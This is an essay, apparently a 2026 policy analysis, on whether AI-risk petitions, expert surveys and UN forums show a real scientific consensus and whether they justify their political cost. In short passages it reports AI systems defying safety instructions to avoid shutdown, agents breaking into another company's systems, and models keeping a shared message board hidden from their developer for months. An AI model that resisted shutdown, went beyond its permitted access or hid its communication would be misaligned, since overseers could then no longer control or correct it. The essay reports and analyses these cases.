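
If donors had created Americans' distrust of AI, one would expect the public to fear what the donors fear. Adelstein says Americans mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank relatively high among the public's concerns. Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter also weakens Sacks's argument. In an entry listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, she wrote that years of "human extinction" narratives had "failed to resonate" with the public.

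Public worry about AI is broad. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a lower net favorability among American voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The Future of Life Institute's poll and others found that large majorities also agree with warnings about extinction or superintelligence when pollsters read them out. But people can agree with such a warning and still name something else when asked what worries them.

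We can't infer what experts believe about AI risk from public opinion, because the public and AI researchers give quite different answers. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put the same question to AI researchers around the world in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and only 9% agreed. Less than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. The two groups agreed on the three most likely harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

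### Why people signed the pause letter

The best evidence about signatories' beliefs comes from a student paper. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. They emailed 143 people, starting with the first hundred who had public email addresses and adding nearly every early signatory at MIT, where both studied. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

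Almost none of these signatories seriously hoped for a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe anybody who signed had expected one. Most did not agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole text. They signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some hoped to alert regulators, and one thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power.

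Struckman and Kupiec describe their sample as exceptionally small and admit that it is biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't contribute, and those people may have been more convinced by the letter than those who did, or less. The percentage of the letter's 31,810 signatories who believed in a catastrophe therefore can't be estimated from this sample. The paper does show that a signature was poor evidence that the signatory believed the text, even among experts whom the institute had approached before publication.

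That isn't necessarily the organisers' fault. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control of civilisation, so a researcher who signed it out of concern about jobs hadn't misread it. The mistake is to count every signature afterwards as support for the view that AI might wipe out humanity.

The Center for AI Safety's statement is much less open to this objection. It is one sentence about one risk, so nobody could sign it because they agreed with a different part. Brownell reported that Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data. When Max Tegmark invited him to sign the sentence on extinction two months later, Brena considered it and declined. He didn't think the idea of AI wiping out humanity had much basis in science, and he found the comparison with pandemics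 manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

Some doubt also remains about the shorter text. The invitation's subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", and some people may have signed partly to be listed alongside them. The text's single sentence also doesn't say how likely extinction is, so researchers with very different estimates could sign it in good faith.

### The missing denominator

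A list of signatures shows how many people agreed but not how many could have signed. If 1,000 researchers sign a letter, they make up more than 90% of a field of 1,100 but only 2% of a field of 50,000.

It isn't clear who belongs to the field of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 different authors on AI-related papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024, including social scientists and people who only applied AI to another subject. The number of signatures on the pause letter equals 19% of that total, but the share of these authors who signed must be a good deal lower, since many signatories weren't AI researchers.

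People missing from a list of signatories may have refused, never heard of it or never received an invitation. Richard Sutton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Brownell that Bengio had asked him to sign the pause letter and that he had flatly refused. He wasn't asked about the extinction statement, and guessed that this was "because it was clear what my position was going to be". Petition organisers have no duty to invite their opponents, but if they don't, nobody can use the signatures to measure disagreement.

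The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a partial exception, because readers could divide the number of signatures from each company by its headcount. But even at Anthropic, where the share was highest, the roughly 90% who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or just been busy.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts that AI researchers broadly agree that a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes the hundreds of people who signed the extinction statement, Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 2023 survey. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything, while the other 62% gave a lower figure. These answers show a broad consensus only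 if a chance well below 10% still counts as a significant threat. It arguably does when the outcome is human extinction, but that is a value judgement, which the survey results can't establish.

### What surveys of experts found

Surveys have a denominator, but their authors have asked such different questions that the results seem to contradict each other.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. It asked respondents for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares, who reused the question at their Harvard event. The mean is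 much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and O'Donovan's team concluded that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology.

In a third, much smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

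| Survey | People contacted | Answers used | What respondents gave | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 (about 15%) | A probability of extinction or similar | Median of 5%, or 10% in one version |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 (4.3%) | Their single greatest worry | 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
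| Field, published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 (10%) | Agreement with statements | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said such risks are overstated |

The first two results are compatible. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but counted alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values) separately. Together the two categories come to at most 7.4%, about the same share as named jobs. Only 10.6% named the most common worry, malicious use.

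The AI Impacts survey has attracted the most criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions asked respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine that can outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

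Dietterich's complaint doesn't apply to the question that Kestin and Soares quote, which asks respondents to make no such assumption. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered other critics in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025). She paid respondents, kept the invitation vague ("the future of AI progress") and compared the people who answered with those who didn't. She considers her methods better than those of O'Donovan and colleagues, who paid nobody and got a much lower response rate.

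The low response rates still leave a lot of room for error in principle. About half of Grace's respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, only about 7% of the researchers she contacted would put the risk that high. If they would all have given at least 5%, the share would be about 93%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey's accuracy depends on how similar the researchers who didn't reply were to those who did.

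Grace's best evidence that they were similar comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents had no strong reason to take a survey to spread alarm, and their median was also 5%. This seems a good answer to the charge that activists skewed the result. But it also makes the number less useful as a guide to the actual risk, because people who have thought little about a subject aren't much of an authority on it. Grace accepts that the figures are rough guesses and thinks their main value is in disproving the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

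Even the 5% may depend on the format of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that in a 2023 survey on existential risk, a change of wording altered respondents' estimates by a factor of 750,000. The post also criticises a newer survey by the same institute, which asked a panel of AI experts to predict what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. It has since corrected the wording.

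### Where experts agree and where they divide

Field's small survey is the most useful source on this question because he asked people why they held their views. His 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20% of respondents thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. It is sensible to hold both views, but a signature list cannot record that combination.

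Safety researchers made up about a tenth of Field's sample, and he recruited most of them through a fellowship in AI safety. But they don't account for the 77%. Asked whether researchers should be concerned, academics averaged 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, people in industry 3.71, and safety researchers 4.71. The groups disagreed much more on whether the risks are overstated, with safety researchers averaging 1.57 and people in industry 3.57.

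Field found that experts' opinions cluster around two pictures of AI. In one, AI is a tool without goals of its own, and people can turn it off if it misbehaves. In the other, sufficiently advanced systems develop a drive to preserve themselves and may not be easy to turn off. In the sample, 51% expected such drives to emerge, and 35% thought people could always turn a badly behaved AI off. Many respondents (63%) knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Field suggests that better explanation might change sceptics' minds. It could, though people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it.

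Other recent surveys, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, show similarly mixed views. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists published in 2025, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and 9.5% were sceptical. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that American experts and the public both wanted more regulation. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, 77% would prioritise an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. But 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

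Researchers therefore largely agree that AI carries serious risks, that some of their colleagues should work on the catastrophic ones, and that governments should regulate more. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner like Bengio, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. No survey cited here shows majority support among researchers for a pause or a prohibition.

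All of these answers are also getting old. The two largest surveys date from October 2023 and the summer of 2024, before most of the incidents and advances that changed the debate in 2026. Opinion has probably moved since then, but we can't tell from letters alone how far.

### How independent is the UN Panel?

The UN's scientific panel avoids some of these problems because its 40 members were recruited through an open call and hold many different views of AI. Critics instead question whether those members are free to write what they think.

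The four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies couldn't outvote the other 36. But the concern Tony Oweke raised for the Council on Foreign Relations extends beyond these four, since industry funds much of AI research and some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable findings. He also points out that member states never agreed on detailed rules for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of governments that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

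Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism two days after the Geneva meeting opened. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) observes that the Panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but gives no amounts or conditions. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the Panel's report contains no declarations from individual members. The Panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own products, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The Panel's secretariat sits in the UN's office for digital technologies, which has its own policies to promote. According to Oweke, member states had specifically wanted to avoid that arrangement.

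Tucker and colleagues say that this is "not evidence of capture". They want the Panel to publish its members' interests, its methods and its disagreements. They also want a standing committee to handle conflicts of interest, rules for when members must step aside, and pooled funding so that no single government's money is tied to a particular report. These requests are modest, and the European Medicines Agency already keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the earlier UN body that proposed the Panel, so they are hardly hostile to the idea.

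Two of their points are weaker. They say it is unclear whether governments filter the Panel's reports, but neither governments nor UN officials approve its findings. They also say the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, but loss of control gets about one page in 39. Still, critics have now accused the report of saying both too much and too little about catastrophe, and the Panel could answer both criticisms by explaining how it chose its subjects.

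### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Scientists can agree for bad reasons, such as a shared bias or a common enemy. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that we should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gave three conditions for this. The people who agree must mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence, which he called social calibration. Their agreement must appear to rest on several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. And they must be socially diverse, so that no shared interest or background could easily explain why they agree.

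The people who think the risk of an AI catastrophe deserves serious work are fairly diverse. Executives who profit from AI and academics in the United States and China both signed the extinction statement. In Grace's survey, the median estimate of the risk was at least 5% in both industry and academia, and among researchers educated in America, Europe and Asia. Women are scarce in all of these groups (18% of O'Donovan's respondents), and the women in Grace's survey expected less extreme outcomes than the men, both good and bad. A few donors may have made the most worried experts more visible, but their influence can't explain why researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

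There is also more than one kind of evidence for this claim. Researchers had theoretical arguments about self-preservation long before they had systems to test. Since then, AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and agents under evaluation at OpenAI have broken into another company's systems. Tucker and colleagues point out that these findings would be more convincing if fewer came from the developers. The findings support the view that control can fail, but we can't tell from them how often a failure would end in catastrophe.

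The claim of consensus is weakest on how likely the danger is. Experts who picture AI as a tool and experts who picture it as an agent may mean different things by "risk", and two people can both call a danger serious while their estimates of its probability differ a hundredfold. Experts do not generally agree on any stronger claim, such as that AI will probably destroy humanity or that governments must prohibit superintelligence, so there is no consensus on those claims to explain.

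Advocates can therefore say that most AI researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, but not that science supports a particular probability or policy. The UN Panel could improve on this fairly easily by publishing each of its 40 members' estimates and reasoning.

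## Backlash and opportunity cost

Even if most AI researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, campaigning on their agreement could leave the cause worse off. A badly received statement may turn people against it, and those who spent months organising the statement might have achieved more by working on something else.

### Why Mowshowitz changed his mind

Zvi Mowshowitz shares the worry behind the 2023 pause letter, and he wrote about the letter both before and after he changed his mind about it. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), he expected a six-month pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He valued the idea almost entirely as a symbol and as groundwork. He thought that if the labs cooperated once on something small, each would have more faith that the others would cooperate later on something large. He was also happy that people who wanted to slow down were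 finally saying so, instead of "sitting back to avoid offending the wrong people".

Mowshowitz already faulted the text for mixing worries about propaganda and jobs with the worry about losing control of civilisation. He also faulted its demand that labs develop powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive, a standard he thought came close to a ban.

By October 2025, Mowshowitz thought he had been wrong to welcome the 2023 pause letter. The labs hadn't paused, so the practice in cooperation he had hoped for never happened, and the letter had done harm. He now describes it as a call for "a widespread regime of prior restraint". He complains that opponents attribute this demand to anyone who voices concern about advanced AI, although most of those people didn't want a pause in 2023 and don't want one now.

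His complaint is credible, but the letter isn't solely to blame. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz called the "de facto opposition leader", set out his position a few days before the letter appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made a far more drastic demand in *Time* soon afterwards, which gave critics something else to mock. But he was responding to the letter, so his article may be one of its harmful effects. The letter also didn't immediately divide the parties, since Fox News reported that Democrats and Republicans were uniting around calls to regulate AI.

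Mowshowitz also thinks the letter weakened the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the sentence two months after the letter, so the letter evidently didn't deter the most important signatories. It may still have affected how officials read the sentence, but that would be much harder to measure.

Opponents later exploited roughly the same faults that Mowshowitz noticed in 2023, so better wording would probably have reduced the damage. But careful wording has limits. The 2025 superintelligence statement did not target ordinary AI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan still called it a "Stop AI" letter.

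### Negative polarisation

Negative polarisation happens when a cause becomes identified with one political side and the other side opposes it for that reason. Take a Republican senator who has no view on safety tests for AI models. If the loudest supporters of the tests are people she distrusts, she may infer that the tests serve their interests. Even if she doesn't, voters in her next primary may punish her for agreeing with those supporters. She then votes against a measure she might have supported if a colleague had suggested it quietly.

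Dean Ball warned about this in October 2025, during a discussion of several AI bills. Mowshowitz called the warning "an important public service", but he thinks some opponents polarise the issue on purpose, treating any mention of extinction as a provocation and then blaming the speaker for their own refusal to consider safety measures. If worried people respond by keeping quiet, they let those opponents set the terms of the debate and give them a reason to keep threatening to politicise the subject.

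This is a good argument against a general policy of silence, but it doesn't show that any particular statement is wise. The senator in the example isn't bluffing, and a clumsily worded statement could lose her vote.

So far, opinion on AI risk in the United States hasn't split neatly along party lines. *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, from the office of the Republican senator Josh Hawley, lists an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act among his bills. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* described a loose but growing movement of AI sceptics whose objections range from child protection to theology. Ball himself told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that AI "doomers" are more at home on the political right than on the left. The organisers of the superintelligence statement recruited both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. This was a sensible precaution,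 because a senator has less reason to distrust a text that her own allies signed.

Polarisation can also start without a petition. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that when LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic in autumn 2025, David Sacks used this as further evidence that the company was left-wing and anti-Trump.

Many American conservatives distrusted the UN long before it took up AI, but their hostility does not seem to have spread to AI safety in general. The Trump administration voted against the UN Panel in February 2026, yet four months later it adopted a domestic safety measure, the voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to certain models.

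The best proof of backlash would be an official who rejected a safety measure and gave a letter or a UN process as the reason. Krishnan's remark and Michael Kratsios's speech to the Security Council are only loosely comparable to that, since Krishnan was criticising the statement itself and Kratsios was refusing international safeguards. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, he objected to its design, saying it singled out models by their size and cost whether or not people used them in risky settings. The case for backlash therefore rests mostly on the testimony of people like Mowshowitz, who have been involved in the debate for years and may be right, but can't show which votes they lost because of it.

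Ball's behaviour is mildly reassuring. Less than a year after he called the superintelligence statement counterproductive, he signed the AI employees' letter about pacing. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* quotes his explanation that the slowdown would be temporary and would leave progress "still much faster than even today's rate". He had changed jobs in the meantime, and the letter was milder, but the earlier statement plainly hadn't permanently put him off joining such appeals.

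### Movements, funders and factions

The fullest argument about backlash, Leicht's 2025 *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, concerns popular movements. It warns safety advocates that public opposition to AI carries weight with politicians because it looks spontaneous. That summer, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Leicht credits to grassroots opposition voiced by Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety groups had visibly organised that opposition beforehand, he argues, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. Politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters think, and protesters a foundation has paid to organise are a poor sign of that.

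Leicht also expects opponents to blame policy experts for the excesses of protesters. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, as long as the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct. Leicht doubts the public would see the protesters and the policy experts that way, because the same donors would probably fund both.

A one-sentence statement by Nobel laureates is less likely to embarrass anyone than a mass movement is, but the point about funding applies to both. Leicht wrote that administration officials were already discounting advice they could link to the main safety donors, and Sacks publicly attacked those donors about two months later.

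A statement can also divide people who were on the same side. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant complained that the post's framing encouraged polarisation and risked hardening loose groups into camps. Another welcomed the superintelligence statement because it broke up what they saw as a false alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who don't. Such a split could help the first group agree on a demand, but the two groups may need each other's votes on more modest measures.

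### What else the money could buy

The opportunity cost of a campaign is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, staff and political attention. A consensus statement that does some good is still a poor choice if the same team could have done twice as much good by working on state legislation.

State legislation has the best record among the alternatives. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, the same month the Red Lines campaign began. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Encode, a youth advocacy group that Leicht holds up as a model, co-sponsored it. The Red Lines campaign has achieved nothing comparable in the same period. But Newsom vetoed the earlier California bill, and Congress could still nullify the laws that states have passed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress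 Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

Election campaigns cost much more. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that in spring 2026 a new group with Sacks's blessing planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* puts the super PACs (political funds that can spend without limit) opposing safety advocates at $200 million. He thinks the two sides will exhaust each other and both end up on the margins of their own coalitions. It would take careful work to tell which votes in Congress this spending changes.

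Technical advice to officials may have contributed to the executive order of June 2026. Hashim reports in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that Ball, who thought the order was a mistake, called it "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration. That suggests it helps to have worried people in government. But Bullock dates the administration's change of mind to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. The advisers presumably succeeded because events had already supported their case. The order's reach is also limited. Dave Kasten, another policy analyst quoted by Hashim, points out that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

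Alternatives such as bills and campaign donations also provoke backlash, probably more than statements do. An industry-backed super PAC chose Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, as its first target. Companies and investors spend heavily against people who might regulate them, and they have less reason to spend against a petition. A reader of Transformer also complained that progressives would permanently distrust Anthropic after it helped defeat one of their congressional candidates. The objection that statements make enemies therefore applies to these alternatives as well.

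### Which resources can move

Most of the resources behind a statement could not have gone into a state bill, although the comparison with SB 53 assumes they could. If each of the 300 prominent people who signed the Red Lines call spent ten minutes on it, their combined effort was 50 hours. A physics laureate who had not signed would not have spent those ten minutes drafting legislation instead.

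Organisers spend months recruiting signatories, checking names and talking to journalists, and many of them could do other political work instead. Whether they would do so depends on their donors. If a foundation would otherwise pay for a lobbyist in Sacramento, the opportunity cost is whatever the lobbyist would have achieved, but it is probably lower if the foundation would otherwise pay for another research paper.

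UN meetings use far more labour. More than 4,200 people took part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva. At two days each, that is over 8,400 days, or about 38 working years at 220 days a year, not counting preparation and travel. Very little of that time came from people who worry about AI catastrophe, and a Brazilian diplomat, for example, would otherwise have worked on something else for Brazil.

The burden may therefore fall most heavily on small governments. If a ministry has only one official who understands AI, she can't attend a meeting in Geneva and write the country's rules on AI in hospitals in the same week. Advocates who urge such a ministry to take part are using its time as well as their own.

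### Signing in place of acting

A related worry is that governments and companies may join a forum or sign a text to avoid doing anything harder. Altman signed the sentence on extinction in May 2023, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, by Fist and Khan, notes that OpenAI's official account supported the employees' letter in July 2026, and that Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Neither OpenAI's support for the letter nor Altman's remark obliged the company to slow anything down.

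A signature substitutes for action, though, only if the company did less because of it. OpenAI would very likely have opposed the California bill even if Altman had never signed anything. His signature also left a record that others can use. Mowshowitz suggests asking the people who signed the 2023 statement to reaffirm it, which would embarrass anyone who has since become less willing to talk about extinction.

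Advocates can also refuse to lend their credibility to companies. Some child safety groups left a coalition on children and AI in 2026 when they realised that OpenAI was funding it. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz thinks Altman helped the employees' letter by not signing it, because people distrust him enough that his name might have made it less effective.

The United States can't use the UN Panel as an excuse for not legislating, since it opposes the Panel. The worry applies more to countries that attend willingly and haven't legislated. More than 20 national leaders called for binding safety measures in September 2026, and most of them could introduce some of those measures at home without waiting for other countries. If they do nothing by the next Dialogue in May, it will be much harder to dismiss the suspicion that the call was a substitute for action.

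### Is political will the bottleneck?

People at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, the French centre that helped to lead the Red Lines campaign, offer the best defence against the charge of opportunity cost. They argue that governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures that they don't apply. For instance, experts have long recommended that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stop a customer from assembling a dangerous virus. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions the idea, but screening still isn't mandatory. By their argument, another paper on what to do would add little, because what is lacking is political will, which depends on what perhaps 100 to 1,000 influential people believe.

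In the French advocates' experience, most senior officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. One meeting rarely changes that. Officials tend to take a problem seriously when they hear about it several times from people who don't seem to be coordinating, so work that a donor considers redundant may persuade a minister. The advocates also cite an estimate that the United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate. If that is right, a new campaign is more likely to compete with research than with the few people who lobby for bills.

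They admit that they have an obvious interest in this conclusion. It is still a strong reply to the view that the money should go to more research. It is a weaker defence of petitions and UN forums, because it mostly supports repeated private conversations in which somebody explains the danger plainly. By their own account, public campaigns have often failed to explain it that way. About ten organisations, most of which had endorsed the Red Lines call, once sent a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks, for fear that officials would stop reading. The French centre declined to sign it and sent its own. Its staff also regret removing a detailed explanation of the risks from the Red Lines campaign's FAQ.

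"Political will" can also become an empty explanation if advocates blame every defeat on a lack of it. One way to measure it is to count the politicians who discuss the issue publicly. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI with broadly human-level abilities, up from a handful in early 2023 but still fewer than one in ten members.

We can't tell how much of the growth came from advocacy. The French advocates concede that Mythos may have done more to make officials aware of cyber risks than all the campaigners together. Similarly, the employees' letter of July 2026 gave people a question to discuss, but much of the alarm that followed came from the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as they learned about the break-in, including that OpenAI's models had shared what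 amounted to a message board for months before the company noticed.

### Complements and substitutes

Whether statements waste resources depends largely on how they affect other work. Two activities are complements if each makes the other more effective, and substitutes if each makes the other less useful. Suppose a safety bill has the following chances of passing.

| What advocates do | Chance if complements | Chance if substitutes |
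|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Statement only | 12% | 12% |
| Lobbying only | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 45% | 31% |

On its own, the statement adds two percentage points, whether it and lobbying are complements or substitutes. Alongside lobbying, it adds 15 points if they are complements, because lobbyists can show a nervous legislator the list of names. It adds one point if they are substitutes, perhaps because the legislators who would have noticed the names are the ones the lobbyists had already persuaded. A group with staff for only one activity should lobby in both cases, since lobbying alone yields 30% and the statement alone yields 12%. Complementarity is a reason to do both only if the group can keep lobbying while it works on the statement.

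One sign that consensus statements complement legislative work is that the same people do both. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 the year after the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, publicly supported the bill. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 is firmer evidence that expert assessments complement legislation. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, called for incident reporting, and lawmakers built SB 53 on the group's recommendations. A long report contains much more material that lawmakers can use than a petition does.

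If consensus statements and UN forums were replacing work on domestic legislation, it would show in how donors spend their money and how companies and governments justify opposing or delaying laws. A donor might close a state lobbying programme to pay for a UN campaign, or a company might cite its signature on a consensus statement when it asks legislators to drop a bill. The most damaging case would be a minister telling parliament to postpone a national AI law until the UN Dialogue reached a common understanding.

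## Groundwork for a later crisis or a new government

Defenders of consensus statements and UN forums can admit that the work has changed few decisions so far and still think it worthwhile, because they expect most of the benefit later. Governments that refuse any serious limit on frontier AI today may want one after a disaster or an election. They will have little time to design it, so they will probably adopt one that others have already designed.

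### Ideas lying around

The economist Milton Friedman gave this argument its best-known form. In a 1982 preface to his book *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, brings real change, and that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as keeping alternatives available until "the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable". Friedman had published a case for floating exchange rates in 1953, when governments tied their currencies to the dollar. The major currencies floated 20 years later, after the fixed system broke down. It is hard to say how much his essay mattered to finance ministers' decisions, because by then they had almost no other option.

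The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that run mostly independently of each other:

- **Problems** are conditions that officials have come to think they must do something about, often because of an accident or a striking statistic.
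- **Policies** are proposals that specialists draft, criticise and revise, sometimes for years before anyone in power asks for them.
- **Politics** covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

A policy window opens when a change in the problems or the politics lets someone link problems, proposals and politics. It usually closes soon, because officials feel they have dealt with the matter or news coverage shifts to other topics. Kingdon also found that specialists rarely keep considering a proposal unless it looks workable and affordable.

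A one-sentence petition would struggle to pass that filter. But petitions are better suited to what Kingdon called softening up, in which advocates give speeches and publish papers for years so that an idea no longer sounds strange when there is a chance to act on it. A senator who first heard of superintelligence in 2023 may find a bill about it less bizarre in 2027.

In a February post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Franklin (2026) applied the argument to a change of government. Franklin thought that the Trump administration was unlikely to change its basic view of AI safety, but that its successor might want to repair relations with allies and would find it easier to accept safety principles that the other major powers already supported.

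### What could be ready

Draft limits are the most obvious thing to prepare. The examples in the Red Lines call are closer to headings than to rules. The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much more specific, with thresholds for the size of training runs and a scheme for tracking AI chips to check compliance.

The UN Panel's members have already agreed on a report. This would help a minister who needs to know by morning whether a runaway AI system is plausible, because the minister wouldn't have to choose between rival experts.

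Forums may also build working relationships, though these are harder to see. Leicht expects little from preventive treaties, but he thinks many of the ways to reach an emergency agreement involve countries with experience of mediation. He names Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India, and worries that such governments know too little about AI to help. The Global Dialogue gives their diplomats a reason to learn about AI and meet each other, although it lasts only two days a year.

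Statements also leave a dated record of who warned of what, which investigators and journalists can use after a disaster. More specific warnings are more useful, though. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu also describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A senator could do more at a hearing with either document than with a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of people.

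### Four conditions

Preparation helps only if an opportunity to act comes before irreversible harm, the material is specific enough to use, the institutions still exist, and the people then in power prefer this remedy to others.

Timing is a problem for anyone waiting for a new president. Franklin hoped for a better reception after 2028, but also saw a reasonable chance of critical advances towards AGI within three years. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worried about an even shorter period. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, this could happen in 2027. Such an attack would presumably give advocates an opportunity to influence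 policy, since it would be very costly but the world could recover. This defence therefore depends on a disaster that is large enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive, and advocates can't control its size.

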